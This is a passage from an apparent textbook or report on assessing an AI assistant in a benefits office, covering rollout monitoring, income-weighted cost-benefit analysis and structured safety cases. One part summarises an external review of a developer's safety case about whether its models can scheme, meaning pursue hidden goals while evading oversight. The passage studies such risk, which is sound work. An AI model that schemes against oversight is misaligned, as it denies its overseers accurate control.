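The people checking closures should not know which team handled a case. If the usual error rate is 2% and the assistant makes no difference, chance alone would trigger the first stopping rule about once in 40 checks. If the assistant doubled the rate to 4%, the rule would be triggered about 19 times in 20. With only 400 cases per group, false alarms would be far more common. These figures assume that cases are independent, so large differences between teams would make the rule less reliable. Before the letters go out, supervisors must also remove any planted errors that caseworkers miss.

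The other limits are starting points, and the office should agree them with the claimants' organisation and the caseworkers' union before launch. If it set them after seeing the data, managers could explain away an unwelcome result. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) argues that monitoring under the EU's AI Act mostly tracks technical compliance and does little to assess whether an institution has the capacity and incentives to use AI responsibly. The measures of workload and waiting times would help fill that gap.

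In *Systemic AI Safety*, a set of questions for health services, Macrae (2026) asks who will review reports of harm and who will decide when a threshold has been crossed. In the benefits office, an analyst outside the caseworkers' chain of command could review the results, and the manager with authority to suspend the assistant should have to act within one working day. Caseworkers would then return to reading full files, at the old daily target, until the office found the cause.

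The last ten teams should wait at least a year, because the comparison ends once everyone has the assistant. After that, the office can keep checking randomly chosen closures and planting errors, and repeat the comparison with a few teams whenever the seller makes a major change. It should also share its monthly figures with the tribunal and other offices that use the same assistant, so someone can add them up.

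## Weighing gains and harms that fall on different people

The benefits office may now have good evidence that the assistant saves caseworkers time, causes some wrong refusals, and adds slightly to the burden on data workers and people near power plants. It still has to decide whether the gains justify the harms, even though most of the people who gain are not the people who are harmed. Li and colleagues note that the productivity gains from generative AI go mostly to users, while the incidents they studied mostly harmed non-users.

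### Choosing the baseline

Every gain or harm is a difference from a baseline. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls this baseline "business as usual", meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued. It includes the errors an office already makes and any improvements it would make anyway. Exaggerating the faults of the old process makes any replacement look better than it is.

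*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. In its experiment, 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers working alone got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96–100% accurate did 27 percentage points better. The chatbot group's result is a large gain over working alone, but would look like a failure if compared with perfect advice. The control group was asked not to use Google or other tools, so their usual accuracy is probably higher than 49%.

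Despite the average gain, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds. A chatbot could therefore help claimants with unusual cases but harm some whose cases a caseworker would have got right without it.

The office should also compare the assistant with a smaller model or an ordinary document search, since a purchase can improve on the old process and still be worse than a cheaper alternative. For a task nobody did before, such as answering claimants' questions at night, the baseline is having no system.

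### Four methods of comparison

Economists convert gains and harms into money so that they can add them up. For risks to life, they use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is £2 million. This is a price for small changes in risk, not for the life of a known person. The estimates of health costs from data centres rely on values of this kind.

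The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. HM Treasury instead values a tonne by what it costs to meet the UK's emissions targets, so an assessor should state which figure they used.

Adding up gains and losses in money means assuming that one person's gain can cancel another's loss. The total is the same whether 500 families lose £3,000 each or 1.5 million people lose £1 each. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), someone who minimises expected deaths must expose one person to a 90% chance of death rather than 100 people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Many people would think that unfair to the one person.

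**Scoring on several criteria.** Assessors can score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the results. Suppose the assistant scores 9 for speed and 4 for accuracy, and a document search scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, the search wins by 7 to 6.5. If speed gets 70% of the weight, the assistant wins by 7.5 to 6.6. HM Treasury advises against simple scoring because the weights lack an objective basis. It accepts a stricter version, with an expert facilitator and "swing weighting", for narrowing down a long list of options. In swing weighting, participants say how much it matters to move from the worst available result to the best on each criterion, for example saving 25,000 hours or avoiding 500 wrong refusals.

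**Weights for poorer people.** An extra £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury's formula reflects this:

Weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, so each pound it loses counts as £2.46. Analysts must also show the unweighted result. They also need to know who gains or loses in the end, which may not be obvious. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into another. For example, a better bus service might raise tenants' rents.

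**Absolute limits.** Some harms should rule out an option however large the gain. In HM Treasury's method, legal requirements and ethical standards can act as constraints, and an option that breaches one doesn't reach the detailed comparison. The office might refuse to buy from a supplier that uses forced labour, and require every rejected claim to come with reasons and a right of appeal to a person.

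A limit on risk itself is harder to defend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, driving through a town slightly raises everyone's risk of death, so an absolute right not to be put at risk would make ordinary life impossible. The office cannot promise that no claimant will receive a wrong decision, since the old process produced some too, but it can guarantee every claimant an appeal. It may have to write that guarantee into its own rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of state AI governance documents, found no measure in effect that gave claimants an AI-specific right to learn that an agency had used AI, challenge its role or have an AI error corrected.

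### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The assistant saves each caseworker six minutes a day, or 50,000 hours a year in total, worth £30 an hour. It also leads the office to wrongly refuse 500 more claims each year. Those claimants lose an average of £3,000 each and never recover it, and each case creates £400 of extra work for appeals staff and advice charities. Claimants' median income is half the national median. The alternative is a document search that saves half as many hours and causes no extra refusals.

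| Pounds per year (invented) | Assistant, unweighted | Assistant, weighted | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' time saved | +1,500,000 | +1,500,000 | +750,000 |
| Purchase and running costs | −600,000 | −600,000 | −250,000 |
| Extra appeals and advice | −200,000 | −200,000 | 0 |
| Environmental damage | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Harm to data workers | −20,000 | −20,000 | 0 |
| Payments that claimants lose | −1,500,000 | −3,690,000 | 0 |
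| Payments that the office keeps | +1,500,000 | +1,500,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+670,000** | **−1,520,000** | **+500,000** |

The assistant passes the unweighted test against the old process but fails the weighted one. The unweighted column follows HM Treasury's rule that an underpayment is a transfer from the claimant to the government, so the claimant's loss and the office's gain cancel, leaving only the £400 of extra work.

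The result depends mainly on whether a pound lost by a poor claimant counts for more than a pound kept by the office, and much less on the exact exponent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an exponent of 1.0 and cites one estimate of 1.5, which would give totals of −£830,000 and −£2.07 million. The assistant would pass only if the weight on claimants' losses were below about 1.45.

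There is also a good case for not letting the two payments cancel. HM Treasury prefers to count money stolen by fraudsters as a loss with no matching gain, because cancelling it would understate the importance of preventing fraud. A claimants' organisation could reasonably ask for the same treatment of money that the office wrongly withholds. That would bring the total to −£830,000 without income weights. However, HM Treasury does require analysts to show transfers when they set out who gains and who loses.

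Better measurement may not settle the disagreement. The assistant breaks even at about 2,175 extra wrong refusals a year without weights, and at about 180 with them. If the office decides 100,000 claims a year, 180 extra wrong refusals would raise the rate by 0.18 percentage points. The planned trial checks 1,500 cases per group, but it would need nearly 100,000 per group to detect that increase reliably.

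Choosing the document search over the assistant gives up £170,000 a year on the unweighted figures and avoids 500 wrong refusals, at a cost of £340 each. A decision-maker who thinks avoiding a wrong refusal is worth at least £340 can choose the document search without setting an exact weight.

### Errors in the total

An assessment can count the same effect twice by listing it under two entries. If caseworkers spend their saved hours checking files, the office can count the value of the hours or of the better decisions, but not both. The supplier's price already covers its electricity bill, so the office should add only the damage that the price doesn't include. The cost of illness near a power plant also overlaps with any fall in house prices that the pollution causes.

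The £670,000 total is also less certain than it looks. It falls to zero if caseworkers save about 3.3 minutes a day instead of six, and people are poor judges of such small savings. HM Treasury tells analysts to reduce expected benefits to correct for optimism. Savings may also shrink if staff lose interest. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a benefits chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. The office should publish a range and the break-even point alongside the total.

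A total can leave out harms in several ways. HM Treasury normally counts effects only on UK residents, so its rules would exclude the entry for data workers if they lived in Kenya. If the office included them and their income was a tenth of the national median, the weighting formula would turn their £20,000 into about £400,000. An average can also obscure harm to people in particular places. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) adjusted water use for local scarcity at nine data centre campuses and found a nearly 12-fold difference per request, although users anywhere can benefit from the answer. The size of the difference depends partly on the choice of scarcity weights.

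The invented total also leaves out the distress of families who wrongly lose support. The office can calculate how large this harm would have to be to change the decision. Divided among 500 families, the unweighted surplus is £1,340 each, so anyone who thinks the distress is worse than losing £1,340 should reject the assistant, even if they can't put an exact price on it.

### The case for and against adding up

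Coldicutt and colleagues describe a safety paradox in which quick gains and slow harms may fall on different people. They doubt that traditional cost-benefit analysis can properly compare the two, and add that traditional safety frameworks don't cover the balance of power that determines which outcomes matter more.

Standard methods give less weight to harms further in the future. HM Treasury reduces most future effects by 3.5% a year and effects on health by 1.5%. A harm worth £1,000 that occurs in 30 years therefore counts as about £360 today, or £640 if it is a harm to health.

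The economist replies that the office has to choose anyway. If it buys the assistant, it has treated the gains as worth the harms, and refusing to write down the comparison only hides it. HM Treasury makes this argument about risks to life, saying that leaving them out of an appraisal would effectively value safety at zero.

A recent dispute in the United States supports the reply. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new standards for gas turbines and stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said its usual method conveyed too much certainty, and that it would still estimate the emissions avoided. Newsday reported that the EPA objected to specific estimates without ranges, which is a good reason to add ranges but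 not to drop the values.

Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said the change deprives the public of key knowledge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*. The Republic reported that an EPA spokesperson said not monetising a health effect is different from not considering it. That is true in principle, but readers will find it hard to compare pollution controls with the illnesses they prevent if only the controls have a price.

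The reply answers the objection that slow harms are hard to measure, but not the objection that the harms fall on the wrong people. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Few large purchases meet that standard, so cost-benefit analysis usually tests only whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, without requiring them to do so. The office could remove part of the second objection by automatically repaying wrongly refused claimants with interest and covering the debts the error caused.

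Another test, from the philosopher John Rawls, judges an arrangement by the position of its worst-off member. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this test to fingerprint checks for food rations, which the test would judge by what happens to a person whose fingerprints no longer scan. For the benefits office, the worst-off might be a family that loses its home. The test protects people whose losses can be hidden in a total, but used alone it could reject a system that helps thousands because that system leaves one person slightly worse off.

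### Who may decide

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) first sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person may have several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. The office's managers would make the decision and benefit from faster work, but they don't risk losing housing support. Claimants bear that risk and also benefit from faster letters. People beside a distant power plant may bear a risk without benefiting at all.

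An analyst can calculate both totals but has no special authority to choose between weights of 1 and 2.46. That choice is political, so someone voters can remove, such as a minister or an elected council, should make it. The decision-maker should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the reasons, which the safety case can then cite.

A welfare project in Amsterdam shows what affected people can add to an assessment. The city developed an algorithm, Slimme Check, to select social assistance applications for further investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the team presented it in late 2021 to a participation council of citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to treating age as a sign of possible fraud and considered the use of personal data disproportionate to the few irregularities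 the algorithm would find.

The developers removed potentially discriminatory variables and went ahead with a pilot in 2023. In its evaluation, the city found fewer false alarms than under the old method but could not determine whether the algorithm discriminated. According to the Pulitzer Center's harsher account, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. The alderman responsible ended development that November, and the elected council agreed the following April.

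The participation council identified specific faults and questioned whether the project was worth doing. The developers acted on the faults but not on the broader question, which is a common danger when an organisation consults people about a system it has already decided to build. The council's influence on the final decision is also uncertain, because an outside expert had recommended stopping too. The benefits office should therefore consult claimants while it can still choose the document search or keep the old process, and should respond in writing to any advice it rejects.

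Participation is hardest to arrange for people outside the country, such as data workers in Nairobi, who cannot vote for the minister and may never hear of the office. Absolute limits matter most to them because they have the least influence over how gains and harms are weighed. Before setting its limits, the office should ask the workers' unions and residents' groups near its supplier's known sites which harms they would never accept in exchange for money.

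## Writing the safety argument and judging its evidence

The benefits office now has appeal records, test results, energy estimates and a list of questions its supplier has not answered. Someone has to decide whether these findings justify using the assistant, and others need to be able to check that decision. A safety case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the assistant is safe for its stated use in this office.

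### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Several leading AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Readers assume the system is unsafe until whoever wants to run it convinces them otherwise. The burden of proof therefore falls on the office and its supplier, and a claimants' organisation does not have to prove that the assistant does harm.

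Many writers divide the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. The office would make the same mistake if it put "the model scored 99%" under "claimants receive correct letters". The missing argument is that the test questions resemble caseworkers' questions and that caseworkers add no errors of their own, which someone can check once the office writes it down.

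A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as test questions based on last year's benefit rules. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how one team collected defeaters by reviewing those from an earlier case, holding a brainstorming session and adding more while drafting. Some remained open in the team's final table. Many would have defeated an argument that the model was incapable of the harm, but they mattered less because the case relied mainly on oversight and other safeguards.

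*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is stricter. Google DeepMind had argued that its models could not yet scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. It acknowledged important defeaters but said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers held that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a defeater is unmitigated. A sensible rule for the benefits office is to leave a defeater open only if a separate safeguard would still protect the claimant.

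### How far three approaches reach upstream

Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. They object that AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because test planes did not crash. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, their safety case starts with what the training data contained before considering filters. It covers early development but is mostly limited to what happens inside the developer's company. The worked example covers weapons and deceptive models and includes no claims about data labellers or power plants.

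Lee and colleagues pay more attention to other companies, mainly as a source of unannounced changes. The buyer does not control a supplier's updates to a model, so it cannot freeze the system it assessed. They also warn that people often judge AI against an existing process that nobody certified. If the office claimed only that the assistant causes no more wrong closures than the old process did, it would be accepting that process's faults. Lee and colleagues divide evidence into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement and field data. Workers' testimony is not a separate family, but an assessor could treat it as field data.

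*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the widest of the three approaches. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument balances safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. It integrates social, ethical and technical reasoning in one traceable argument, and is grounded in established safety practice, such as matching effort to risk. A complaint that one town bears most of the pollution can go under equity, but the office still needs its supplier map to know which town to visit. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

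### A safety case for the benefits office

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI with a physical body, recommends that the top claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority and what risk is acceptable. The office's top claim might be:

> Release 4 of the assistant, running on the supplier's March model, is acceptably safe for summarising claims and drafting letters in this office. This holds as long as a caseworker approves every letter, the daily target does not rise, and results stay within the published limits. "Safe" here includes safety for claimants, caseworkers, the supplier's workers and people who live near its data centres.

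The top claim holds only if all five sub-claims hold, because they cover different groups of people and a good result for one group cannot make up for a bad result for another. The results below are invented.

| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It misstates a rule in at most 1% of answers | One error in 500 questions drawn at random from real queries | The supplier may change the model | Supported for this version |
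| Use | At most 15,000 wrong answers a year reach claimants | Caseworkers missed 30 of 600 planted errors over three months | Real errors may be harder to spot | Supported, after a comparison with errors found on appeal |
| Non-users | Claimants whose payments stop by mistake get them back before the next rent is due | Dates of corrections, and calls to a random sample of claimants whose cases closed | Some people never complain | Supported, because the calls reached people who had not complained |
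| Suppliers | Everyone who labels data for the model earns a living wage and can see an independent clinician | Payslips and off-site interviews at every contractor | Contractors may hide subcontractors | Supported, after a check of the contractors' payments |
| Infrastructure | No site that runs the assistant uses unpermitted generators or an overstretched water supply | Permits and water records for three of the five sites | The cloud company will not name the other two | Not supported |

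With 500 questions, the office can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1% only if the model gets no more than one wrong. One month of planted errors would not be enough to support the claim about use. The limit of 15,000 assumes that the model produces 200,000 wrong answers a year and caseworkers miss 7.5% of them. If caseworkers really missed 7.5%, they would still miss ten or fewer of 200 planted errors about one month in nine. They would miss 30 or fewer of 600 only about 1% of the time. The two sub-claims are also connected, because if the model's error rate doubled and caseworkers still missed 5%, 20,000 wrong answers would reach claimants, which is above the limit.

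The infrastructure sub-claim fails because it covers all five sites and the office has evidence for only three. The top claim then fails too, and the office cannot call the assistant "80% safe" on the grounds that four of the five sub-claims hold. The office doesn't know the conditions at the other two sites, so the failure doesn't show that anyone near them is being harmed.

An independent auditor could inspect the two sites under a confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, the seller could agree to run the office's queries only at the three known sites. That would make the sub-claim true, but the cloud company might move other customers' work to the undisclosed sites. The office could also limit the top claim to claimants and caseworkers and say publicly that it no longer covers the data centres' neighbours, which would be honest but would do nothing for them. If none of these options is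 acceptable, the office should not buy the assistant.

### What counts as evidence

A wider claim changes both what the office can use as evidence and how much each piece can support.

| Evidence | In a test of the model | In a whole-system safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Usually the main result | Supports only a narrow sub-claim about one version of the model |
| Records of operation | Usually left out | Main evidence about use, including appeals, closures and near misses |
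| Inventories of suppliers, sites and materials | Left out | Show what the claim has to cover |
| Measurements by outsiders | May repeat the developer's tests | Can confirm or contradict a supplier's figures for air, water and noise |
| Testimony | Usually left out | Counts once the assessor has compared it with documents or other witnesses |
| Missing data | Does not affect the score | Counts against every claim that needs the data |
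| Old results | Remain true of the version tested | Expire when the supplier, model, site, staffing or use changes |

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, because real use involves conditions the test left out. This caution is useful for tests made of ordinary questions, but a benchmark full of deliberately difficult questions could overstate the risk. They also recommend combining failure rates with how often each situation occurs. Suppose two assistants have the same benchmark score because each gets 10 of 500 rules wrong. If the first assistant's ten rules come up in 1% of the office's 20 million annual queries and the second's in 0.1%, the first gives 200,000 wrong answers a year and the second gives 20,000.

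Testimony differs from a score as evidence because one moderator's well-supported account of being refused treatment is enough to disprove the claim that every worker can get care.

Several documents may also amount to one piece of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared assumptions and common causes of failure. A seller's water report, a cloud company's sustainability report and an auditor's letter could all repeat the reading from one faulty meter.

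The office has to decide how strong the evidence for each sub-claim must be. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case noted that the case did not analyse how critical each claim was or how much confidence each one needed. A claim that could lead to a family losing its home if it were wrong needs stronger evidence than an estimate of carbon emissions. The office should set these standards before it sees the results, as with the stopping rules for its rollout.

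*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains why evidence about AI agents can go out of date quickly. Traditional safety cases depend on the product and evidence staying fairly stable and on people managing each change. With agents, AI tools may select or write the evidence, and changes may come too fast for people to update the case by hand. The paper recommends recording changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate the argument.

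The office can attach such events to each piece of evidence. If the supplier replaces the model, the 500-question test expires, and the planted-error results become doubtful because the new model's mistakes may be harder to notice. The data centre permits remain valid. If managers raise the daily target, the planted-error results expire but the 500-question test remains valid.

### From model tests to claims about deployment

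Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined the gap between tests and real use in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a paper from May 2026. Alignment here means, roughly, that an AI system does what its users need and intend. They describe a deployed system's behaviour, B, with a simple formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model. S is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory, search tools and the screen. C is the context, including users, their tasks and oversight. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

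Their example is two medical tools built on the same model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, one tool passes the question straight to the model. The other first asks for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. The tools behave differently, but testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define four levels of evidence: the trained model, its responses to fixed prompts, its interaction with a user, and its deployment within an organisation. They want every claim to be supported by evidence from the same level as the claim. Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, which matters a great deal to a caseworker who has to approve a letter. Only one covered users' control over how the model reaches its answer, and only partially.

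They also ran three models under four kinds of scaffolding and scored 180 transcripts. When the scaffolding instructed the model to help users verify its answers, the verification score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. OpenAI's older GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four kinds. Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded weakly and did best as a plain chatbot. The benefits office therefore can't assume that instructions that worked for another customer will work on a different model.

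Vishwarupe and colleagues propose comparing models inside the same fixed scaffolding, in answer to the objection that only model tests are cheap and consistent enough to compare products. They also respond to the objection that companies already learn from usage data. Clicks and completed tasks, they argue, measure the company's goals and may not show whether users can check an answer. They accept that their eight features come largely from research on human-computer interaction, and that a different list would reveal different gaps.

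The formula's logic is sound, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for any particular product. The experiment shows that scaffolding changes what a model writes. It did not test whether people caught more errors as a result, so by the paper's own standard it cannot support a claim about deployment. The office's planted-error test would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Absolute claims and accepted risk

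In "Unsafe at any AUC", Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high its AUC (area under the curve), a common score for how well a model separates two categories, such as harmful and harmless text. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.

On this account, people first define the losses they want to avoid. A safety claim is a claim that the system will avoid those losses in every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. A single loss can disprove the claim, but no amount of trouble-free operation can prove it, because the next case may be different. In risk management, people instead try to keep the probability of a loss below a tolerable limit.

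An absolute safety claim works well where the office can enforce it. For example, the software can prevent a caseworker from closing a person's claim while a document that arrived on time is waiting to be scanned. If even one such closure occurs, the safety claim is false, and someone has to find out why instead of dismissing the closure as within an acceptable error rate.

The standard is less useful for letters. Neither the assistant nor the old process can avoid every wrong letter, so both would be unsafe by this standard, and the office would still have to choose between them. The standard also covers only the states that analysts foresee. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that precautions can reduce risk without eliminating it, and that systems must be able to survive failures.

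*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Defense, proposes the top claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". It states that no system is entirely free of risk, so decision-makers must compare the known remaining risks, and the risk of having misunderstood them, with a stated tolerance. It requires new checks at intervals or after particular events. The framework is also meant to speed up the adoption of military AI, which gives its users a reason to set a high tolerance.

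British safety regulation limits that freedom by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the software block costs £20,000 and prevents the 2,000 wrong closures a year caused by the scanning delay. Counting only the first year, that is £10 for each wrong closure prevented, so the office could not call the cost disproportionate, even if its error rate was already below the agreed limit.

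Kroll and colleagues object that such thresholds can make a risk look controlled when financial pressure has only made people more willing to tolerate it. It is also hard to prove that a threshold has been met. If checkers examine 3,000 random closures and find none wrong, the office can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean almost 100 wrong closures among 100,000 a year.

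The office should make absolute claims about anything that software or a firm rule can prevent, and set limits on the rate of errors it cannot eliminate. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice at large technology companies, where managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds this "error budget", new features may have to wait. They class this as risk management rather than safety, but value it because managers commit themselves before commercial pressure builds up.

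### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A person who has to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues also object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

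Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to cases written at the end of development. They argue that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development and stays under review until the system is retired. This answers Bowen and colleagues well, because British military safety practice does continue after release, but it is a weaker answer to Greenblatt, since a team that spends years on one argument may become more attached to it. The problem is also not limited to newcomers in AI, since safety engineers have their own term, "paper safety", for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

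The paperwork can also hide problems. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, and say researchers have yet to establish whether documenting AI systems makes them safer. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 organisations' reports on how they manage AI risk, which found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. The update also says that few developers use safety cases so far, and that experts disagree about whether these suit general-purpose AI.

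One remedy is to appoint critics. Kroll and colleagues cite work by Bloomfield and Rushby, who build scepticism into each stage of the argument. But experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent is not genuine or colleagues treat it as a formality. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold but could not stop it. A critic at the benefits office would need access to the records, protection from retaliation and the power to delay the rollout.

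Some AI researchers propose that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Despite that history, a counter-argument could still be useful here. The claimants' organisation could write a short one, and the office would have to answer each point.

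*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that outside reviewers' independence reduces conflicts of interest and makes their findings more credible, although it offers only early tests of its own method. The review of Google DeepMind's case adds that reviewers should identify the weakest parts of a case and judge the remaining risk themselves before they read the developer's assessment.

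Reviewers should also watch for assumptions that change after a bad result. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss. If caseworkers at the benefits office miss too many planted errors, a manager might suggest that real errors are easier to spot. An outside reviewer should decide whether the evidence supports this, and until then the sub-claim about use should count as unsupported.
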